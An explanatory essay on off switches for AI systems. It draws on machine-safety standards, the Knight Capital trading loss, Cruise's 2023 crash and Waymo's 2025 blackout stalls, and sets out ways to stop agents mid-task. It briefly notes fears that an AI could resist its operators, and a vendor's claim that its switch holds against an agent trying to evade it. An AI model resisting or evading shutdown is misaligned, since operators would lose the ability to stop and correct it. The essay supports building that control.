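# Should AI systems have a reliable off switch? The case for one, and the argument from dependence on tools

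## What an off switch is, and why to want one even for well-behaved AI

An off switch is any means by which people can promptly and deliberately stop an AI system while it is running. It can be a physical switch on a rack of servers, but more often it is a command, a cancelled password or a change to a list of permitted users. The systems that matter most here are deployed ones, meaning those already in real use. Examples include a chatbot that handles a bank's customers and an agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or changing code. In news reports and draft laws, the usual term is "kill switch", which means an emergency off switch, often one that an authority can order somebody to use.

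The idea of an off switch comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), an explainer published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The subject became prominent in AI the same year. On 18 September, as researchers were leaving AI companies with warnings of catastrophe, the governor of California set up a panel of experts and told it to consider a kill switch for advanced systems (The Indian Express, 2026). So the public argument has mostly been about machines that turn on people. But an off switch also has more ordinary uses, and the case for having one can rest on those alone.

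People may also have a working off switch but depend too heavily on the system to turn it off. A hospital, for example, may have a switch for a system but no longer be able to run a single ward without that system.

### Ordinary reasons to stop a system

Here are six reasons to switch off an AI system, each with an invented example:

- A defect: after an update, a shop's assistant quotes last year's prices to everyone who asks.
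- Misuse by a customer: a client of an AI company uses its writing agent to send forged invoices.
- An unlawful use: a court finds that a landlord's tenant-screening model discriminates and orders the landlord to stop using it.
- A changed purpose: a clinic bought a model to summarise letters, and its staff have begun ranking patients with it, a use that nobody tested.
- An investigation: after a wrong dose, a hospital wants to freeze its dosing system as it stood that night.
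- A change of mind: a school decides that pupils should write their own first drafts after all.

None of these systems resists anything, and several work exactly as their makers intended. Engineers have long recognized that a machine can be dangerous even when it works properly, as when a saw catches a sleeve. ISO (1996), the international standards body, listed malfunctions, human errors and "normal operation" among the sources of hazards for which a machine needs an emergency stop.

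The closest thing to an official statement of this for AI comes from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Item Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. ("Supersede" here means bypass.) It also calls for people who know that doing so is their job.

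NIST's playbook for the framework lists similarly ordinary reasons why deactivation may be necessary: the system has reached the end of its life, its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates, the organisation lacks the capacity to fix it, or no feasible fix would meet legal requirements. NIST advises organisations to set thresholds for deactivation beforehand, keep a backup system ready, preserve material for forensic and legal review, and decide what a repaired system must achieve before anyone turns it on again.

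Manage 2.4 applies when there is a mismatch with intended use, so it doesn't cover the school that simply changes its mind. Part of this gap is covered by Map 1.4, under which organisations should re-evaluate the business case for AI systems they already have. The framework is only advisory, and NIST is now revising it.

Some researchers also fear that an AI system could one day resist its operators or act against them. That would be another reason for a switch, but it is a separate subject, and the six reasons above do not depend on it.

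### What makes a switch reliable

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines the integrity of a safety system as its ability to perform its function "as and when required". By this definition, an off switch on an AI system has to work when someone uses it, act before the harm is done, and stop everything it should stop. Someone also has to have tested it, and it has to leave the system in a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm.

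Machine safety has a number for the first demand: the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. This is the average chance that a safety function will fail on an occasion when someone or something calls on it. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by this number, and level 2, for example, covers values from 0.001 up to, but not including, 0.01. Lundteigen works through a function with a PFD of 0.005, which sits inside that band. It may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, then

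rate of accidents = rate of demands × PFD = 1 per year × 0.005 = 0.005 per year,

or one accident in 200 years on average, where without the safety function there would be one every year.

The measure suits functions that people need less than once a year on average, which would hopefully include an emergency stop for a whole AI service. For functions used more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. A company that halts individual agents every day would have to use this hourly measure for the control that halts them.

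Establishing such a number takes a lot of testing. If a switch fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01, that chance falls below 5% after about 300 trials. So a company needs about 300 clean stops in a row before it can claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that its switch qualifies for level 2. Ten clean stops are compatible with a switch that fails a quarter of the time.

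Even 300 trials would not be enough, because the trials have to resemble the emergency. Lundteigen cautions that the PFD leaves out some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data and assumptions. The main omission is systematic faults, which are mistakes in the design rather than parts wearing out. These matter a great deal for AI services, whose switches are mostly software. A shutdown script that omits one group of servers will miss it every time, however many drills the company has run on the others. Engineers had the same worry in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays. Software faults could go unnoticed for years until some rare condition triggered them, and an update could introduce new ones. This is why a safety integrity level also sets requirements for how people design, document and test the system, which become stricter at higher levels.

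Speed depends partly on how easily a person can reach the control. An emergency stop, under ISO's definition, takes a single human action. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014) adds that the control must be clearly visible and quickly accessible, because a split second may be crucial. A popular design for small drilling machines used a hinged flap with a red button on it, so that hitting the button pushed the flap down onto the real stop control underneath. But the flap could stay open, and then pressing the red button did nothing. The Commission's working group concluded that the device could not count as an emergency stop, since nobody could rely on it at all times. A shutdown command that only one engineer has permission to give has much the same defect, because nobody can use it while that engineer is asleep.

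How quickly people need to be able to stop an AI system depends on what it does. Axios reported in September 2026, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That would be fast enough for an agent that drafts reports, but far too slow for one that sends payments.

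Stopping everything is harder with software than with a drill, because a drill is in one place. An agent may have started other agents, scheduled a job for midnight or sent instructions to another company's system, and all of these may continue after the agent stops. Rules for machines show what a safe state requires. Under the European requirements, as Lundteigen (2026) summarises them in *Machine Safety*, a loss of power must not create a hazard, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. Havtil (2025), the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, says that resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine, and that the emergency stop supplements other safeguards but never replaces them. For some systems, such as a car in traffic, simply stopping can do harm.

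The most useful rule to borrow from machine safety may be that a machine under wireless control must stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct signal. The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further for autonomous mobile machines. If such a machine has a supervisory function, which lets a person stop it remotely or send it to a safe position, it must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. An AI agent built on the same principle would halt whenever it lost contact with its monitor, without anyone having to notice the problem first.

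### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2021), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which carry over quite well to AI.

In a category 0 stop, the operator immediately removes power from the moving parts. The standard calls this an "uncontrolled stop", as quoted in a product manual from the motor maker JVL. The machine coasts, drops or jams. The equivalent for an AI service is to kill the running processes or cut the electricity, and to cancel the agent's passwords at the same time. This leaves the agent's work half done. For example, it may have charged a customer but not yet recorded the order.

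A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. An AI agent stopped this way would accept no new tasks, finish or undo its current step, and save a record of its progress. The operator would then shut it down and cancel its access. This is gentler than cutting the power immediately, but it relies on the faulty system to behave well for a little longer, which somebody who doubts the system may not want.

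In category 2 the machine also stops under control, but the power stays on, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for the company's robot arms. The AI counterpart is a pause button. The model stays loaded, the agent keeps its passwords and permissions, and one command sets it going again.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, and it must override every other function in every mode, according to JVL. A category 2 stop is for changing a machine's operating mode and is not permitted when there is danger, according to *Stop Category*, a guide to the standard by the sensor maker wenglor. By that standard, much of what software companies might sell as an off switch is only a pause. Typing "stop" into a chat window is weaker still, because the request goes through the system the user wants to stop.

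### Where someone can stop an AI service

A drill has one plug. A commercial AI model runs on many chips in many buildings, and reaches its users through networks, accounts and other companies' software. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore speak of "intervention levels", from the hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has its "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the switch there, who need not be the model's developer. For an ordinary commercial service the levels look roughly like this, though contracts vary:

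| Level | Who can act | Narrow effect | Broad effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The chip's owner or the data-centre operator | One chip | Every chip that runs the service |
| Data centre | The operator, or the electricity supplier | One customer's machines | The whole building and all its tenants |
| Network | Internet providers, cloud companies, a customer's own technicians | One internet address | Connections among many addresses |
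| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | One way of reaching the model | The model, for all its users |
| Account or agent | The customer's administrator, or the supplier | One request | A company's entire account |

The most developed ideas for chip-level off switches are still proposals. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip that each check whether the chip has a valid licence to run. The check uses public key cryptography, which lets anyone verify a licence's signature but only the issuer sign one. It also uses random numbers to prevent a user from reusing an old licence. To switch the chip off, the issuer would only have to stop renewing its licence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, noted that some commercial products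 already use hardware licences of this kind, but that their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

For data centres, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls that include limiting the links between chips, which would restrict how many can work together, and sorting workloads by type. Both are imprecise ways to stop one bad customer. For that case, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest disconnecting chips, blocking the customer's internet address, restricting its access to the API (the interface through which other software calls the model), or blocking its harness (the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act).

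Products for the narrowest level are already on sale. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft claims that the stop order holds even against an agent that tries to evade it.

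With so many switches, someone has to choose which one to use. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that, before issuing a stop order, responders establish where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked. For the forged invoices, they should close one account. Withdrawing the model from everyone would also stop the invoices, but every honest customer would lose access.

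The most common objection to kill switches is that they are impractical. The Indian Express reported that most experts hold this view because AI services run in data centres across the globe with backup systems for outages, an abrupt shutdown could disrupt power grids or finance, and hackers might seize the switch. The first two points are reasonable objections to stopping a whole model everywhere at once. They matter little for a shop that wants to turn off its own assistant, and most of the ordinary reasons for an off switch call for a stop of about that size. The worry about hackers applies at every scale. A PFD counts only the times when a switch fails to stop the system, so it doesn't measure whether strangers can press the switch or whether it goes off by accident.

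### Who holds the switch

The user of an AI system, its supplier, or a government can hold the switch, and who should hold it depends on the reason for having one. The school that changes its mind needs its own switch and should not have to ask the supplier's permission. A forger will not switch off his own agent, so the supplier has to be able to do it. Stopping an unlawful use may require a court or regulator, which will usually order the user or supplier to act. Some current American proposals would let officials order a shutdown directly.

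Users who choose to stop using a tool can pick the moment, arrange a fallback (an older model, a rival product or people who can do the work) and start using it again later, but they may have none of these options if a supplier or government takes the tool away. Castro (2024) raised this concern in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, which opposes plans to build controls into AI chips to enforce export rules. He argued that users in the US and abroad would worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing. His objection is to who controls the switch, so it doesn't count against a switch that users control themselves.

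But that case depends on the user still being able to stop. According to an old argument about machines, people who come to depend on a tool gradually lose that ability, as their skills fade and they arrange other things around the tool. On this argument, a tool that its users can no longer give up is not just a tool anymore.

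## Knight Capital in 2012: a firm that could not stop its own software

People sometimes fail to stop a system for reasons other than dependence on it. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its trading software spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The software was not AI in today's sense, and it did nothing to prevent a shutdown. Knight could have borne the lost business from switching it off much sooner than it did.

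The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The morning of 1 August

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, was a router that took in an order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill it.

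The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

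In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated it. This was safe only if every server had the new code. From 27 July Knight copied the code to the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

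The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 on 1 August, when orders for early trading reached the router and an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

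When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. The technology team began looking for the cause while the router kept sending orders.

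The team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural remedy when trouble follows an update. This made things worse because the previous version still contained Power Peg, and further incoming orders now activated it on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, resulting in 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. (The SEC's (2013) press release on the settlement gives the figure as more than 4 million orders, but the settlement order itself gives it for completed trades.) Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

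Knight's software also hurt other traders. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press article *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival, helped bail the firm out and merged with it in 2013.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

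As an illustration, suppose that the losses ran evenly over the 45 minutes:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute.

If the losses had built up at a steady rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved about $409 million, or 89% of the total. The real rate cannot have been so steady. The failed fix spread the fault to more servers, so the first minutes were probably cheaper than the later ones, and large positions usually cost disproportionately more to sell off. An early stop would therefore probably have saved even more.

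An automatic stop could have come far sooner than five minutes. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the combined value of shares held and shares owed. Knight ended the episode with a gross position of about $6.65 billion. If that position built up evenly, it grew by about $2.5 million per second, so the account exceeded its limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

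### Why Knight did not stop sooner

Knight eventually stopped the orders, so it had some means of doing so, but it had nothing to prompt their use. The SEC found no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had certain strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

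Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team to find and repair the fault while the system was still trading. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a malfunctioning system. An engineer without such guidance might hesitate, because the router carried at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares. Disconnecting it would have been a large commercial decision, and the fault might have turned out to be trivial.

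It was also hard to stop only the faulty part of the system, because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources and staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from. Disconnecting everything would not have required a diagnosis, and the firm, which was losing $10 million a minute, could have looked for the cause afterwards.

So an off switch needs a trigger, which is a condition set in advance under which someone or something will use it. It also needs a person with the authority to use it without consulting others first. Testing only the switch won't reveal that either is missing. Even a switch with a very low probability of failure on demand would not have helped Knight, because for most of those 45 minutes nobody there seems to have called for a stop.

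Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added an automatic trigger to stop that system from quoting after a trade, but did not ask whether its other systems needed one. Its compliance reviews had the same weakness. In the first, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

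### The rules for trading software

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, with some requirements taking effect that November. The rule requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

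The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as it had lost on average every 70 seconds during the incident.

The rule is still in force. In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). That December, FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, again included a section on the rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report also had a new section on generative AI. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the report, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), autonomous AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

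The American rule is mostly about keeping bad orders out of the market. EU law also explicitly requires an off switch. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The article has applied since 3 January 2018, according to *Article 12 Kill functionality* in the legal database Better Regulation.

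ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may build its kill function from a combination of switches and procedures that suits its systems, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Article 12 would not have saved Knight by itself. Cancelling unexecuted orders does nothing about completed trades, and a faulty router would simply have sent new orders. Other parts of the same regulation come closer to Knight's problem:

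- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on (Article 15).
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an event (Article 16). At the average rate, Knight lost about $850,000 in five seconds.
- Firms must test their contact procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency (also Article 16).
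- Compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who does (Article 2).
- Firms must have a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and must review and test their emergency arrangements every year (Article 14).

The first two requirements provide triggers, and the others help to ensure that somebody can act on them.

Trading venues have a switch as well. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a public authority has suspended trading.

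The most recent guidance is ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). It says firms should check the cumulative volume or value of child orders against the parent order, because an algorithm could otherwise get stuck in a loop, almost exactly as Knight's did. Firms that use somebody else's algorithm should have the "unconditional capacity" to suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. ESMA also warns, with AI in mind, that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change in an algorithm that nobody has tested.

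### How much of this applies to AI services

The router was trading far more shares than its customers had ordered, which a basic check could have caught. Language models learn their behaviour from data, and their mistakes are often much harder to detect. Bad advice can look just like good advice, and counting outputs won't distinguish the two. Automatic triggers are more promising for AI agents, because it's possible to count and limit actions such as making payments, deleting files and sending e-mails. Such a limit would stop an agent that issued ten thousand refunds in a loop, but it wouldn't catch a single refund to the wrong person.

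Stopping is also cleaner in trading, at least for unfilled orders, which a firm can cancel without leaving anything behind. Completed trades remain after a shutdown, and Knight was left with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Much of what an AI agent does, such as sending an e-mail, is like a completed trade in that switching the agent off does not undo it. The EU regulation requires trading firms to have other arrangements for managing their outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. A company that uses agents would need something similar, such as a record of what each agent has started and a person who can finish or reverse it.

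The exchanges are the hardest part to reproduce for AI agents. A trading firm's orders go through a limited number of venues that can identify which member sent each order and cancel it. An AI agent might work through a web browser, a bank's software and a company's e-mail, and no single institution handles all of its actions. The nearest equivalent is the supplier's control over access to the model, but the supplier loses that control when a company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers.

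The organisational lessons carry over best to AI, because they don't depend on how the software works. An AI service can have a threshold for stopping, a named person who may stop it, and a way to reach that person at night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms about agents rightly defaults to a pause if any doubt remains, but 30 minutes at Knight's average rate of loss would have cost about $307 million. ESMA's point about suppliers also applies to any business that buys its AI from somebody else.

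Knight's failed fix is also relevant to AI systems. When a company's new AI model misbehaves, it is safer to stop the service before choosing a replacement than to restore the old model immediately. If staff have since rewritten the instructions and connected tools to suit the new model, the old one may do worse with them.

How readily a system should stop depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. A false alarm at Knight would have meant some lost business and annoyed customers, who could presumably have sent their orders through another broker. That loss would have been small next to $460 million, so a sensitive automatic trigger would have made sense. But a sudden stop can do damage even in trading, and the EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. A sensitive trigger is dangerous when an unnecessary stop could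 injure someone.

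## Driverless cars: when stopping is itself dangerous

A driverless car can injure someone by stopping. If it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it, and if it stands in a junction, a fire engine may not get through. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over both problems. In the *ODI Resume* (2024) that closed the case, investigators counted 7,632 episodes of hard braking, appropriate or not. They found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured people such as pedestrians or cyclists. They also reviewed cases of cars becoming stuck and found no crashes or injuries, but warned that the risk depended heavily on where a car stood and whether its hazard lights made it visible.

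When a driverless car can't carry on, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines this as a "stable stopped" condition meant "to reduce the risk of crash". Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense, as the self-driving safety expert Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Under this definition, a car stopped in a tunnel might qualify as much as one parked at the kerb.

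Designers therefore have to choose how a system should fail. It can stop where it is as soon as something goes wrong, which for a car takes little more than working brakes. Or it can keep working long enough to reach a better place or hand over to somebody else, which engineers call "fail-operational". An airliner has to do this because it can't stop in mid-air. So does a car that relies on its driver to take over, since the driver may need several seconds to look up and grasp what is happening. To keep going, a car needs backup steering, power and computing, which cost money. It also needs a fairly accurate picture of its surroundings when something has already gone wrong.

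### Cruise in 2023: a car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and came to a stop. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. These figures come from the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's investigation of the company's dealings with regulators.

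After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, which side of the car was struck, and how severe the impact seemed. The software worked out the side from where the sensors had last tracked the object. But the woman was lying low and close to the car, and its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot.

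Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. The car performed a safety manoeuvre that might have suited the collision the software had recorded. The manoeuvre ended when the woman's body held the car back, one of its wheels spun, and the mismatch between wheel speeds triggered a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis that got stuck and blocked traffic had pushed designers the other way. The choice can be put as a comparison. Suppose that staying put does an expected harm *S*, through blocked traffic and the chance of another crash, and that moving does a harm *M* if somebody is under or right beside the car,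 which has probability *p*. Ignoring other risks, pulling over makes sense only if

*p* × *M* < *S*.

*p* is tiny on an ordinary trip but large just after the car has hit what may be a person. An operator can then look through the cameras to find out whether anyone is there, and *S* grows only slightly in the meantime.

Stopping the fleet took much longer than stopping the car. Cruise kept its other cars running after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation with immediate effect, though the company could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. The department said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's other vehicles would respond to accidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose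 that the car had moved after the impact. The law firm concluded that staff had tried to show officials the whole video, but that a bad internet connection had probably disrupted the video and nobody had mentioned the dragging.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. With the updated software, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would have remained stationary. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so on that estimate about 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions would have been expected. The chief executive was right that the event was rare, but this also meant that nobody could have relied on ordinary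 driving to reveal the problem.

### Waymo in 2025: cars that waited for an answer

Waymo, another robotaxi company in San Francisco, did have its cars wait for people when in doubt, but this caused a different problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

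According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for a "confirmation check" first. The worker gives advice but doesn't take control of the car. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the car waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told the city's supervisors that the cars had little trouble early on, but that by evening their requests were overloading the remote staff.

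An example with invented numbers shows how badly such a system can degrade. Suppose that 800 cars share 20 remote workers and that each request takes a minute, so that the workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks once every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour, and hardly anyone waits. In a blackout, each car needs help again after ten minutes of driving. The workers still give only 1,200 answers an hour, or one per car every 40 minutes:

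800 cars ÷ 1,200 answers per hour = 40 minutes per car.

Each car now drives for 10 minutes and then stands for 30, so about 600 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment. Every car is behaving cautiously, but they all need the same few people at once.

The real delays were milder. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). San Francisco's emergency agencies reported that driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response in three events. Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers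 and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026).

The overload also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so the people who most needed cars moved had to wait too, according to a summary of the supervisors' hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Some robotaxis blocked others. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a company that treats each car as independent. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

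The remedy that night was a larger, better organised stop. San Francisco's mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road, and the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A trigger like the one Knight Capital lacked, set to the length of the queue for remote help, might have started this withdrawal before the mayor called.

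Afterwards Waymo began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. Fewer requests for human confirmation should shorten the queues, but people will also check fewer crossings, so the cars have to be good at crossing dark junctions alone. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they are, although Waymo's account doesn't separate out those that a person had confirmed.

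### Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

Stopping an AI agent halfway through its work can also cause harm, because it can leave other people's records inaccurate. Suppose an agent instructs a bank to pay a supplier $8,000, and somebody switches it off before it has marked the invoice as paid. When it restarts, it finds the invoice still marked as unpaid and pays a second time. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, which the agent saves before it contacts the bank, so that the bank can refuse a duplicate.

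Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 files to a new system and stops after 60,000. If it deleted each original as it went, neither system has all the files. If it copies everything first, checks the copies and deletes the originals last, people can stop it at any time before the deletions begin and still have the old system intact. This takes longer and needs storage for two sets of files.

Locked records are a smaller but common nuisance. A program often locks a record while changing it so that nobody else can edit it. If the agent stops before unlocking a customer's record, staff can't update it. A lock that expires after five minutes solves this, but it might expire while a slow agent is still working, and then two programs could change the record at once.

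These remedies make an abrupt stop less harmful. Another approach is a category 1 stop, in which the agent finishes its current work first. Software engineers call this draining. It helps to divide the work into short steps with a checkpoint, a saved record of progress, after each one. If every step takes ten minutes and the order to stop comes at a random moment, draining takes five minutes on average and ten at worst. During that time a faulty agent may go on doing damage. Draining is worth it if

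harm per minute × minutes left < cost of cleaning up after an abrupt stop.

If an agent is giving away $20 a minute in mistaken discounts and needs six more minutes, draining costs $120, less than a $500 clean-up. At Knight's rate of loss, draining would have been far too expensive. Shorter steps reduce the wait, but saving progress more often slows the agent down during normal operation.

Nobody can unsend an e-mail, so a company could hold each outgoing one for ten minutes. Stopping the agent would then also stop its most recent messages, but every e-mail would go out ten minutes late.

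The Cruise crash also suggests that an AI agent should not be in charge of cleaning up its own unfinished work when it is stopped. The car's attempt to reach a safer place relied on the same tracking that had just lost the woman. Similarly, an agent that has misunderstood its task may misunderstand how to undo it. A simple program outside the AI model can more safely keep the list of unfinished steps, reverse them where possible, and cut off the agent's access when a time limit runs out. Server software often works this way already, sending a process a request to finish, waiting some seconds and then forcing it to stop.

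### Choosing how hard to stop

Cruise's cars had a scale of five "degraded states", which set how a car should respond to a malfunction. Exponent reproduced it in its analysis. An AI agent could have something similar:

| State | What the Cruise car did | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept working until the end of the shift | Keep working and report the fault |
| 2 | Finished its trip under stricter limits, then returned for repair | Finish the current task with fewer permissions and take no more |
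| 3 | Pulled over to a safe place at the side of the road | Finish the current step, save progress and stop |
| 4 | Used its backup system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions | Let a separate program finish or undo the step |
| 5 | Stopped quickly in its lane | Cut off all access at once |

According to Koopman, the spinning wheel triggered a gradual stop, so the Cruise car took another three seconds to come to rest. A harder stop would have been better for the woman, but on an open road with a lorry close behind, it might have caused a crash.

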